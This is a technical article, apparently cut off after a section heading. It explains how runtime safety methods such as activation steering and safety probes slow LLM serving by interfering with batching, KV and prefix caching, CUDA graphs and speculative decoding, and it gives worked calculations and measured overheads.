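# How runtime safety methods slow language model serving by breaking batching, caching and speculative decoding

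## How language models are served, and what a FLOP count leaves out

Runtime safety methods act on a language model while it answers a request, rather than changing it during training. Some read or alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Others run a second model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Some change how the model chooses its next word. Watermarking, for example, biases that choice in a pattern that software can later detect. Other methods discard an answer and generate a new one, or rewrite the text going into or coming out of the model.

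Runtime safety methods all add computation. The simplest measure of this is the FLOP count, the number of floating-point (arithmetic) operations a computation needs. But a company running a language model pays for time, and a computation's FLOP count can be a poor guide to how long it takes. Companies serve models through an inference engine, software that runs a trained model for many users at once, such as the open-source vLLM and SGLang or NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Much of an engine's speed comes from processing many requests together, reusing stored results and drafting several tokens ahead. A safety method that prevents any one of these can increase delay and reduce capacity much more than its FLOP count suggests.

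### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In one run through all its layers, called a forward pass, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The serving engine draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

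Each new token depends on the earlier ones through an operation called attention. Every layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and uses the scores to take a weighted average of their values. The keys and values of old tokens stay the same as the answer grows, so the engine computes them once and keeps them in GPU memory, in a store called the KV cache. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* on running large models, explains that without this cache the engine would have to push the entire text through the model again for each new token.

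Serving a request has two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel, fills the cache with the prompt's keys and values, and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one per forward pass, because it cannot process a token before choosing it. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced vLLM, attributes most of a single request's latency to decode.

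Users notice the two stages separately. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer, and it consists of the wait in the server's queue plus the prefill. Time per output token is the average delay between tokens once the answer has started. The operator also watches throughput, the tokens or requests the server completes per second across all users. Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues (2026) warn in *GAUSS*, a Microsoft report on a simulator for such servers, that a deployment can show healthy average throughput while part of its traffic misses its latency targets. The throughput lost to a safety method is therefore a poor guide to the delay a particular user experiences.

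### Equal FLOPs, unequal time

In every forward pass, the GPU reads the model's weights from its memory and does arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the pass takes as long as the slower of the two.

The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters occupy about 16 GB in 16-bit precision, at two bytes per parameter. The H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, reads memory at 3.35 TB per second according to NVIDIA, so every decode step takes at least about 4.8 milliseconds, the time needed to read the weights. The arithmetic for a single request takes only about 0.016 ms. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes about 16 billion operations, and the H100 can perform roughly 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. (NVIDIA's specification gives 1,979 trillion, but that figure is for matrices in which half the entries are zero.)

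When 32 requests share the step, the GPU reads the weights once and applies them to 32 tokens. The arithmetic grows to about 0.5 ms, but the GPU can do it during the 4.8 ms it spends reading the weights. The step therefore takes about as long as before but yields 32 tokens instead of one, which raises the server's output from 210 tokens a second to about 6,700.

Prefill uses the hardware even better. A prompt of 2,048 tokens needs about 33 trillion operations, which take the arithmetic units about 33 ms, so reading the weights no longer limits speed.

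| Work on one H100 | FLOPs per token | Least GPU time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one request | 16 billion | 4.8 ms | 210 |
| Decode, 32 requests together | 16 billion | 0.15 ms | 6,700 |
| Prefill of a 2,048-token prompt | 16 billion | 0.016 ms | 62,000 |

The table omits KV cache traffic and the arithmetic of attention itself. Even without these, the same 16 billion operations can take 300 times as long in one setting as in another.

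If a safety method forces one request to run alone, its FLOP count per token stays the same, but it takes up to 32 times as much GPU time. A 500-token answer would occupy the GPU for 2.4 seconds, long enough for a batch of 32 to produce 16,000 tokens. The engine could instead alternate steps between that request and a batch of all the others, but this would double the other users' time per output token from 4.8 to 9.6 ms.

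The factor of 32 is an upper limit, because every request brings its own KV cache and batching does not spread the cost of reading it. How To Scale Your Model gives the minimum step time as

(batch size × KV cache per request + weights) ÷ memory bandwidth.

For a model with the shape of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes 128 KB per token. It stores a key and a value for each of 8 attention heads in each of 32 layers, and each key or value is 128 numbers of two bytes. If each request has 2,048 tokens of context, 32 requests add 8.6 GB to the 16 GB of weights. The step then takes at least 7.3 ms, and the batch produces about 4,400 tokens a second, 21 times what one request would get. Longer contexts reduce the gain from batching further.

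In tests of OPT-2.7B, a small and older model from Meta, *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that execution time was nearly constant up to 32 requests. Throughput rose only 34-fold between one request and 256, from 225 to 7,607 tokens a second. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) profiled vLLM on the H100 NVL, a variant with somewhat faster memory, and found that bandwidth stops limiting dense models in decode at roughly 25 to 49 requests. So 32 requests is about the limit for treating execution time as nearly constant. The same paper identifies one reason small batches waste so much arithmetic capacity. The chip's 16-bit matrix instruction always processes 64 rows, and each request fills only one in decode, so a single request uses 1.6% of the instruction's capacity and eight use 12.5%.

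The 4.8 ms figure is optimistic for a single request. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 with one request at a time and a context of 2,048 tokens. The minimum time set by memory bandwidth was only about 30% of the measured step time. The measurement used ordinary PyTorch code rather than a tuned inference engine, and part of the extra time was spent launching operations on the GPU.

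### Keeping the batch full

Early servers formed a fixed batch and waited for its longest answer to finish before admitting new requests, so the slots of shorter answers sat idle. Continuous batching, which Bharadwaj and colleagues trace to a system called Orca, removes finished requests and admits waiting ones after each step, so a new request waits for one step instead of a whole batch. Engines also split long prompts into chunks and run each chunk in the same forward pass as the decode steps of other requests. The chunk uses arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle, and a long prompt no longer stalls the other requests.

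Both techniques rely on running every request in the batch through one forward pass, with the same weights and the same sequence of operations. This is harder when a safety method applies to only some of the requests.

Memory also limits batch size. An 80 GB H100 that holds 16 GB of weights has at most 64 GB left, enough for the KV cache of about 490,000 tokens of the Llama-shaped model, or about 240 requests of 2,048 tokens each. Earlier engines fit far fewer requests because they reserved a contiguous stretch of memory for the longest answer each request might produce. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the memory these engines set aside for the KV cache held actual token data. vLLM divides the cache into small, fixed-size blocks and allocates them as an answer grows, much as an operating system allocates pages of memory. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, this raised throughput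 two to four times at the same latency. A method that keeps extra keys and values in memory, for a second model or a spare copy of an answer, leaves room for fewer requests in the batch.

### Reusing the cache between requests

Many requests to a service begin with the same text. An operator may put the same long instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, and each turn of a chat repeats all the earlier turns. Prefix caching keeps the KV cache for this text and reuses it when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, which removes most of the prefill.

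The match has to be exact because, from the second layer on, a token's key and value depend on all the tokens before it. The same word after a different opening therefore has different cache entries, and changing one token near the start makes the entries for all later tokens unusable.

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a page of the engine's documentation, describes how the engine finds a match. It gives each block a hash, a short fingerprint that it computes from the tokens in the block and the fingerprint of the block before. Two blocks with the same fingerprint therefore have the same history back to the first token. The engine caches only full blocks. In the documentation's example, with blocks of four tokens, a new prompt shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier one and gets 8 of them from the cache, because the third block matches only halfway. The fingerprint also covers anything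 else that changes the entries, such as an image in the prompt or the identifier of a fine-tuned adapter (a small set of extra weights). An operator can add a secret value, a "salt", to keep one customer's cache apart from another's. Blocks remain available until the engine needs their memory for something else, and it gives up the least recently used ones first.

Reusing the stored entries doesn't change the output, because the model would have computed the same ones anyway. With blocks of 16 tokens, a repeated prompt of 2,048 tokens needs at most its last block recomputed. Siavashi and colleagues found that matrix operations kept the GPU's pipelines about 97% busy in an uncached prefill, but only about 9% busy after a cache hit. Prefill had become something like a decode step, which in the worked example means a drop from 33 ms towards 5 ms. Adding a safety instruction of a few tokens at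 the end of the prompt means computing only those extra tokens. Putting it at the front brings back the full 33 ms, unless later requests repeat the instruction word for word and so build up a new shared prefix.

### CUDA graphs and eager execution

A forward pass consists of many separate GPU operations. In eager execution, the CPU launches each one individually. When the GPU is fast and the operations are small, the GPU finishes each operation before the next launch arrives and then sits idle. A CUDA graph is a recording of the whole sequence that the GPU can replay with little work by the CPU. Both methods do the same arithmetic, so their FLOP counts are the same.

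Replay works only if the sequence of operations stays the same. The engine records graphs for a range of batch sizes and pads each live batch up to the nearest recorded size. Ordinary Python code does not run during a replay, so an engine cannot simply call a new Python function between two layers of a recorded model. If an operation cannot be recorded, the engine can cut the graph there, run the operation eagerly, and resume with the next recorded segment. In SGLang's example, a forward pass takes 12 launches in eager execution, 4 with a breakable graph, and 1 with a full graph. According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, by default vLLM uses a full graph for decode and a piecewise graph for batches that contain prefill, and it falls back on eager execution when no recorded graph fits.

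LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang*, an August 2026 post by SGLang developers and engineers at Meta, reports how much CUDA graphs speed up prefill. The team ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on four of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs, with one request at a time and a single output token. Prefill ran 1.70 times faster than eager execution with a breakable graph and 1.93 times faster with a full graph, which SGLang still labels experimental. Compared with the full graph, prefill took about 14% longer with the breakable graph and 93% longer with eager execution. A safety method that needs a few breaks in the graph may therefore slow prefill much less than one that switches graphs off.

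These figures come from a setting that favours graphs. Latency stayed flat while the prompt length varied 32-fold, which indicates that launches rather than arithmetic took up the time. Larger batches make each operation larger, so launch time matters less. The speed-up also depends on the hardware. In Chen's decode tests with Qwen-2.5-7B, graph replay gave a speed-up of 1.26 times on an H100 but only 1.03 times on the L4, a cheaper GPU whose slow memory hides the launch time. For vLLM on the H100 NVL, Siavashi and colleagues estimate that launching would take up to about 30% of a decode step.

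### Speculative decoding

Decode generates only one token each time the GPU reads the weights, because each token depends on the one before it. Speculative decoding avoids this limit by having a small draft model propose several tokens, one after another, which the large target model then checks in a single forward pass. That pass takes about as long as an ordinary decode step, because the GPU spends most of the time in both reading the same weights. Groups at Google Research and DeepMind developed the method independently and described it in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), respectively.

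The draft model gives token x probability q(x), and the target model gives it probability p(x). The engine goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and keeps each with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token from the distribution proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which covers the tokens that the draft model rated too low. If it keeps the entire draft, the same pass also supplies one more token. The resulting text follows the target model's distribution exactly, whichever draft model is used. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) restates that the speed-up depends on how many drafted tokens are accepted, and that a draft model closer to the target gets more of them accepted.

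The chance that the engine keeps a drafted token is called the acceptance rate. It is the sum over all tokens of q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which simplifies to

a = Σ min(p(x), q(x)),

the overlap of the two distributions. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with draft probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and target probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The overlap is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. In the remaining fifth of cases the engine rejects the draft and always substitutes the third token, the only one that the draft model underrated. That token then appears with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, as the target model requires.

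If the engine drafts k tokens at a time and acceptances are independent of one another, one pass of the target model yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. An acceptance rate of 0.8 and five drafted tokens give 3.69 tokens per pass. The time of the draft model comes off this gain. If one of its steps takes a fraction c of a target step, the speed-up is the same expression divided by (1 + kc), so a draft model that takes 5% as long as the target reduces 3.69 to 2.95.

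Treating guesses as independent is a simplification, because some stretches of text are much easier to guess than others. The DeepMind group obtained a speed-up of 2.46 times on programming problems and 1.92 times on news summaries with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using comparable sampling settings. The group suggested that the many stock phrases in code help the draft model. On the programming problems, Chinchilla generated text faster than memory bandwidth would allow at one token per pass.

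The FLOP count is misleading here too, because speculative decoding speeds up generation while increasing the number of operations. In the case with 3.69 tokens per pass, Leviathan and colleagues calculate that the target model performs 1.63 times as many operations as in plain decoding, because it also scores tokens that the engine then rejects. The extra operations add almost no time while the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity, so the method helps less on a heavily loaded server.

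The speedup from speculative decoding depends on the overlap between the target distribution p and the draft model's distribution q, so a safety method that shifts p can remove much of the speedup even if it leaves the draft model unchanged. With five drafted tokens, a drop in the acceptance rate from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the yield from 3.69 to 2.38 tokens per pass, a loss of 35%. Any FLOPs the method adds slow serving further.

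The effect of such a loss on the whole server depends on how many requests it affects and for how long. The request described earlier, which has to run alone, takes 32 times the usual GPU time. If one request in a hundred runs alone from start to finish, the server's total GPU time rises by 31%. If those requests run alone only for the first 10 tokens of a 500-token answer, it rises by about 0.6%. Assessing a safety method therefore requires knowing which of these optimisations it stops, for which requests, and for how long.

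## Activation steering for some requests in a shared batch

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. The simplest form adds a fixed vector at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers that the layer passes on for one token, v is a list of the same length that represents a concept such as refusal, and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. Developers usually compute v by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one set's average activations from the other's.

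Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* that most methods steer all inputs alike and make the model worse on those that need no steering. A service might therefore steer only the requests a classifier flags, or use different strengths for different groups of users, while all of these requests share a batch.

Steering adds very little arithmetic. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025), a Stanford blog post, estimates that adding one vector at one layer of a typical 7-billion-parameter model raises the FLOP count by about 0.0002%. A low-rank edit, which computes the change from h with two thin matrices instead of adding a fixed vector, adds about 0.003% at rank 8. These figures are probably too high, because the formula behind them gives about 2.2 billion operations per token, whereas a model of this size performs about 14 billion.

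### Measured slowdowns

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built EasySteer, a steering framework on top of vLLM, and timed it on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 28 layers, on mathematics problems. The table shows throughput in tokens per second and the loss relative to unsteered vLLM.

| Steering | Batch, answers up to 128 tokens | Batch, answers up to 2,048 tokens | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens |
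|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,248 | 7,563 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| One vector, one layer | 9,194 (−10%) | 7,244 (−4%) | 60.6 (−11%) | 58.6 (−14%) |
| One vector, all layers | 8,991 (−12%) | 7,074 (−6%) | 53.3 (−21%) | 56.8 (−16%) |
| Three vectors, all layers | 8,307 (−19%) | 6,854 (−9%) | 44.4 (−34%) | 52.3 (−23%) |

Most of the slowdown is a fixed overhead that appears as soon as steering is on. In the batch with short answers, steering one layer caused a 10% slowdown, and steering another 27 added only two percentage points. If arithmetic were the main cause, the slowdown would be about 28 times as large for 28 layers as for one. The overhead probably comes from the Python code that wraps each layer and works out what to edit.

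Xu and colleagues used vectors filled with zeros, so that steered and unsteered runs produced answers of the same length. This isolates the time steering adds per token, but real steering also changes the length of answers. In a separate experiment, they steered a model away from overthinking and cut the number of tokens by 40%, which would save far more GPU time than applying the vector takes. A vector that makes the model refuse would usually shorten answers too.

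IBM measured a much smaller loss in a demonstration of its plug-in for vLLM. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) timed Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct at 2.67 seconds without steering and 2.71 seconds with it, which is 1.5% longer. Steering the same model in Hugging Face Transformers, a library that researchers commonly use, took 25.1 seconds. Most of that ninefold gap probably comes from the library, which lacks many of an inference engine's optimisations, but Ko and Chen give no unsteered time for it. They also don't report the GPU, batch size or answer length, so their 1.5% does not contradict EasySteer's 10%.

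### Finding one request's tokens in the batch

An engine with continuous batching lays the tokens of all current requests end to end in one matrix, with one row per token. Suppose request A is in prefill with six tokens, while B and C are in decode with one token each. The matrix has eight rows, and B occupies the seventh. To steer B alone, the engine has to add the scaled steering vector αv only to row 7. At the next step, A may have a single row, which would move B to row 2.

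*vLLM-lens*, a plug-in by Alan Cooney for reading and steering activations in vLLM, keeps track of the rows as follows:

1. The caller attaches the vector, its strength, the layers and, optionally, the token positions to the request.
2. The plug-in sends the vector to the worker processes that run the model, usually one per GPU. It also installs hooks, which are Python functions that PyTorch calls when a layer finishes its computation.
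3. In each forward pass, the hook reads two lists that vLLM maintains. One records where each request's rows begin, and the other records which request each range of rows belongs to.
4. The hook adds the vector to the rows of the request that asked for it. If several GPUs share the work of each layer, all of them make the same edit.

In this design, all requests still go through one forward pass, so a steered request can share a batch with an unsteered one or with one that uses a different steering vector.

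The hooks conflict with CUDA graphs because Python code does not run during a replay. Recording the hook's GPU operations in the graph would not help, because every replay would then edit row 7, whichever request was there. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on IBM's plug-in, states that PyTorch hooks work only in eager execution.

In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) measured how much this slows a loaded server. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on A100 GPUs, with enough waiting requests to keep the batch full, and compared NNsight and TransformerLens, two research tools that use eager execution, with vLLM at its default settings, which include CUDA graphs. Steering a single layer raised the average time between tokens by 154% with NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens. Blum and colleagues attribute the slowdown to eager execution, but that is unlikely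 to be the whole cause. In Chen's H100 tests, described earlier, graph replay made decode only 1.26 times as fast for a model of similar size. TransformerLens also lacks the other optimisations of a serving engine.

EasySteer's general mode did about as badly in this comparison, although Xu and colleagues measured a loss of only 10%. Their baseline may also have run without CUDA graphs, which could explain the difference. In their single-request test, unsteered vLLM took 14.7 ms per token, about three times as long as the A6000 needs to read the small model's weights.

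### Steering inside a CUDA graph

A recorded graph always performs the same operations, but the numbers in memory can change between replays. Steering can therefore work inside a graph if the choice of rows becomes data:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + mᵢαv

The mask m holds a 1 for each row to steer and a 0 for every other row. Before each forward pass, code outside the graph finds which rows belong to which request and writes the mask to a fixed address in GPU memory. The recorded addition then runs on every row and has no effect where the mask is 0. This does more arithmetic than the hook did, since it processes the unsteered rows too, but it is much faster because the graph stays intact. To use different vectors for different requests, the engine can store an index for each row and use it to look up a vector in a table.

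Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *PreFT*, implemented such a mask for learned activation edits in a modified version of vLLM. They compute the mask from the same list of row boundaries that vLLM-Lens uses. They wrote the edit directly into the layer's code after finding that wrapping it in a separate custom operation split the graph, which added more overhead than the operation saved.

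OrigaMI uses one bit for each pair of request and application, where an application is any small program that reads or edits activations. With this design, steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B raised the time between tokens by 1.2%. Blum and colleagues tested nine applications on four models, the largest with 123 billion parameters, and found an average throughput loss of 1.84%. Editing every layer reduced throughput the most. The losses add up when applications run together, and six at once reduced throughput by 9.7%.

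Safety methods often have to make a decision during the forward pass as well. One of OrigaMI's applications compares the activation at layer 12 with a vector that represents the condition for refusing, and adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23 if the two are similar enough. Sending the comparison to the CPU and waiting for the result would interrupt the graph, so OrigaMI leaves the result in GPU memory, where the operations at the later layers read it.

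A tool can avoid more of the slowdown if it can express the steering method in this form. EasySteer now has a mode that adds a single vector inside the full graph, and Blum and colleagues found that the mode's overhead was about as low as OrigaMI's. For more complex edits, EasySteer splits the graph and runs Python between the pieces, which reduced throughput by up to 39%. Since a redesign, IBM's plug-in has also built steering into CUDA graphs by default, and it lets each request override the vector, strength and layers.

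### The precedent of LoRA adapters

Engines had already solved a similar problem for LoRA adapters. LoRA fine-tunes a model by leaving a weight matrix W unchanged and learning two thin matrices, A and B. The layer then computes Wx + αBAx. A company can keep one base model in GPU memory and offer hundreds of fine-tuned versions, each with its own small adapter.

The simplest way to serve an adapter is to add αBA to W in advance. This adds no work per token, but every request in the batch has to use the same adapter. Two earlier research systems, Punica and S-LoRA, kept the adapters separate. They multiply the whole batch by W at once, then use special GPU code to apply the right A and B to each request's rows. Adapters that no current request uses can stay in CPU memory. vLLM adopted both ideas.

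Batching adapters this way still slows serving a lot. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues served Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 with up to 32 requests at a time, spread over 32 rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible. An alternative that edits activations only during prefill had 1.93 times the throughput of LoRA and stayed close to the speed of the model without any adapter, so LoRA ran at roughly half the plain model's speed.

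Steering should be much easier to batch than LoRA. In these tests, LoRA modified seven weight matrices in each of 32 layers, so the engine had to select the right adapter for each row in 224 places. A steering vector needs one addition at one layer. For this model, the vector takes up 8 KB in 16-bit precision, compared with about 5 MB for a rank-1 adapter. OrigaMI's 1.2% is consistent with this expectation.

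Adapters also change the keys and values computed for a given text, so vLLM includes the adapter's identifier in its cache fingerprints. The fingerprints need to identify any steering applied to the text too.

### Why steering conflicts with prefix caching

Suppose the engine adds αv to the output of layer l for every token in the prompt. Layer l+1 computes its keys and values from that output, so the keys and values change in layer l+1 and all later layers. Those in layers 1 to l don't change. A later token that the engine does not steer still attends to the altered values in layer l+1, so its own keys and values change from layer l+2 onwards.

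A steered and an unsteered request with the same system prompt need different KV caches. If the engine steers a 32-layer model after layer 16, the prompt's cache entries for the first 16 layers are the same in both requests. vLLM still can't share them, because each block in its cache covers all layers and the engine can reuse a block only as a whole.

None of the values that vLLM lists for the fingerprint describes steering, so the engine treats steered and unsteered cache entries as the same. When a steered request arrives and an unsteered request has already cached its system prompt, the engine finds a match and loads the unsteered entries. The hook or mask then acts only on the tokens that still need computing, so the entire system prompt goes unsteered, without an error message.

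Some of the steering effect survives if the method also steers generated tokens, but almost none may remain if it steers only the prompt. A test on a freshly started server would not reveal the fault, because the cache is still empty and the engine computes every token.

The reverse error can also occur if the steered request comes first. It fills the cache with steered entries, which later requests that should not be steered then reuse. A vector meant to make the model refuse one suspicious user could then make it more likely to refuse everyone with the same system prompt.

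Current tools mostly avoid the problem or leave it to the operator. The vLLM-Lens documentation explains how to set layers, strength and positions for each request, but does not mention prefix caching. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues turned off prefix caching in their benchmarks. In OrigaMI, requests that share a cached prefix cannot use different applications, which Blum and colleagues list as a limitation.

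vLLM's cache salt, which operators normally use to keep customers' caches apart, offers a way around this. An operator could assign one salt to each steering setting, for example a hash of the vector, layers, strength and token positions. Requests with the same setting would then share a cache, and requests with different settings would not.

The salt protects only the engine's own cache. Large services often add a second cache that many servers share, so that a conversation can continue on a different machine. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined three connectors between vLLM and such shared caches. All three matched cache entries by their tokens and some general facts about the model, and none received the salt or the adapter's identity from the engine.

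When Song and colleagues then had a request load entries from the wrong adapter, accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.64, again without an error. They did not test steering, and a single steering vector may change the entries less than an adapter does. But a connector that drops the salt would mix up steered and unsteered entries in the same way.

Their fix adds the missing information to the key. The identifier must be the same on every server, so it can't be the number a server assigns to an adapter, since each server numbers its adapters in its own order. In their tests, the longer key changed the time to load an entry by at most 0.34 ms, less than the variation between runs. The correct lookup therefore adds little delay, and the remaining overhead is the memory and computation for separate copies.

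### Five steering settings and one system prompt

In this example, the Llama-shaped model from the previous section runs on an 80 GB H100 with 64 GB free for the KV cache. The system prompt has 4,000 tokens, each request adds 1,000 tokens of its own, and the service uses five steering settings, including no steering. At 128 KB per token, one copy of the system prompt's KV cache occupies 0.52 GB and takes about 65 ms of prefill to compute.

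| Treatment of the system prompt | Memory for its copies | Requests that fit | Prefill of the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy for everyone, no per-request steering | 0.52 GB | 484 | Once |
| One copy for each of five settings | 2.6 GB | 468 | Once per setting |
| Prefix caching off | 0.52 GB per request | 97 | For every request |

Keeping the five settings apart in the cache reduces the server's capacity by 3% and requires four additional prefills, about 260 ms in total, as long as the copies stay in the cache. If an operator instead disables prefix caching because steering makes it unsafe, capacity falls by 80% and every request's time to first token rises by 65 ms. At ten requests per second, the repeated prefills alone would occupy the GPU for 65% of the time.

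On a smaller GPU, separate copies of a prefix take up a larger share of memory. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that an L4 holding Llama-3.1-8B has room for at most 15 requests of 4,096 tokens if they share nothing, or 139 if 90% of every prompt is a common prefix stored once. By the same calculation, storing five copies of that prefix would leave room for about 104 requests, a quarter fewer.

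The number of steering settings matters more than the number of steered requests, because each setting needs its own cached copy of the system prompt. On the H100, 122 copies would fill the entire cache. A service that calculates a slightly different strength for every user would lose nearly all the benefit of sharing copies between requests, but rounding the strength to a few fixed levels would keep most of it. The engine also discards copies for rarely used settings first, so they are often gone when the next request needs them.

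Serving engines can avoid keeping separate copies of a prefix's keys and values if the model's own activations determine when to steer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train a small classifier for each layer that maps a token's activation to a number between 0 and 1. That number sets how strongly the engine steers the token, and the method takes 2d + 2 operations for an activation of d numbers. The steering strength depends only on the token and the text before it. If the engine applies the same classifiers and vectors to every request, the same prefix produces the same keys and values, and all requests can share them. Steering conflicts with prefix caching only when something outside the prefix, such as a flag on a user's account, determines the setting.

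### Steering only the answer

The engine can also steer only the tokens that the model generates, not the prompt. All requests can then share the system prompt's cache entries, whatever their steering settings. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) applied its steering vectors to each new token during decoding and described its choices as current best practice.

The model computes the first token of the answer from the last token of the prompt, so steering that begins with the first generated token comes too late to influence that token. This matters for refusals, where the opening words often determine the rest. The engine can fix this by also steering the last prompt token. That token normally belongs to the user's message rather than the shared system prompt, so steering it reduces cache reuse only slightly.

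Steering also conflicts with caching across turns of a conversation. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) describes how the next turn reuses the KV cache of earlier answers as well as earlier prompts. If the first answer was steered, the second turn therefore loads its steered entries, even if the operator has since switched steering off.

If the engine has discarded those entries, or the conversation has moved to another server, the old answer goes through prefill as part of the prompt. An engine that steers only during decode will then compute unsteered entries for the same text, so whether the earlier steering still affects the model depends on how busy the server was between the two messages. This makes the method's behaviour hard to test and reproduce.

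The engine could remove the inconsistency by steering every token in the model's answers, whether it is generating the token or processing it again in a later prompt. It would also add the steering setting to the fingerprint from the first steered block onwards. A cache hit and a fresh computation would then give the same entries. Requests with different settings could still share entries for the system prompt and first user message, but would need the same setting to share later turns.

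PreFT, by contrast, edits activations only on prompt tokens. Decode then runs at full speed, which explains most of PreFT's advantage over LoRA. A service with a long system prompt would need a separate cached copy of that prompt for each edit. The benchmarks could not measure this overhead because they ran with prefix caching off.

### Speculative decoding under steering

Steering alters the target model's probabilities and can therefore change the acceptance rate. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) writes that rate in a form that makes the effect easy to bound:

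a = 1 − ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The sum measures the distance between the target's distribution p and the draft's distribution q. Suppose steering changes p to p′, moving a share d = ½ Σ |p′(x) − p(x)| of the probability from some tokens to others. If the draft model stays the same, the new acceptance rate is at least a − d. A vector that moves 10% of the probability can therefore reduce an acceptance rate of 0.8 to 0.7 at worst. With five drafted tokens, the yield would then fall from 3.69 to 2.94 tokens per pass, a loss of 20%. The acceptance rate could also rise if steering moves the target closer to the draft.

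The loss is probably uneven. A refusal vector may completely change the first few words of an answer but hardly affect the rest, since both models can easily predict how a refusal continues once it has started. Steering that changes tone or style would affect tokens throughout the answer. The operator could also steer the draft model, but it would need its own vector because it has its own activations.

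There appears to be no sound published measurement of how much steering lowers the acceptance of draft tokens. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues did not test their system with speculative decoding. EasySteer's benchmark uses zero-valued vectors, which leave the target model's probabilities unchanged, so it would not show a loss even with a draft model running. A useful test would apply a working safety vector to the target model at its normal strength, leave the draft model unsteered, and count accepted tokens separately for requests that trigger the steering and for ordinary ones.

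## Reading a model's activations to run a safety probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates, for example, whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Unlike steering, it leaves the activations unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation of one token at a chosen layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers train w and b on activations from harmful and harmless prompts. If the score exceeds a threshold, the service can refuse the request, stop the answer or run a larger model as a second check.

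The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. Each Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe needs 8,192 operations per token, about 0.00005% of the model's 16 billion. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes larger probes that Google DeepMind developed for its own models. These pass each activation through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units and then through ten attention heads. For activations of Llama's size, this would take about 840,000 operations per token, or 0.005% of the model's own.

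To judge a whole prompt, a probe has to combine information from many tokens. In an attention probe, each head gives token j a relevance s(j) and a danger score u(j), then averages the danger scores with weights proportional to exp(s(j)). This seems to require going back over all earlier tokens whenever a new one arrives. But Kramár and colleagues show that the probe can update the sum of the weights, Z, and the average, A, one token at a time:

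Z(n+1) = Z(n) + exp(s(n+1))

A(n+1) = A(n) + [exp(s(n+1)) ÷ Z(n+1)] × [u(n+1) − A(n)]

The engine needs to keep only two numbers per head and can discard each activation after use, so arithmetic and memory use don't explain why some tools for reading activations make a server several times slower.

### Waiting for the CPU

The slowdown comes from moving activations to the CPU before scoring them. Normally the CPU launches GPU operations ahead of time, and the GPU works through the queue. A simple Python hook interrupts this in the following way:

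1. The GPU computes the activation at the chosen layer.
2. The hook asks for a copy in CPU memory. The CPU stops launching operations until the GPU has caught up and the copy is complete.
3. The GPU has an empty queue and sits idle until the CPU launches the next layer.

A tool that reads all 32 layers this way causes 32 of these waits in every step. These hooks also force the engine into eager execution, as steering does.

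Decode produces little activation data. One activation of Llama-3.1-8B takes up 8 KB, so all 32 layers produce 256 KB per token, or 8.4 MB for a batch of 32 requests. The PCIe 5.0 link between an H100 and the CPU can carry about 64 GB per second in each direction, so copying this data takes 0.13 ms, while the decode step itself takes at least 7.3 ms. Copying takes longer relative to the computation in prefill, where a prompt of 2,048 tokens produces 537 MB. Copying that takes 8.4 ms, compared with 33 ms for the prefill itself.

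### Exporting every layer

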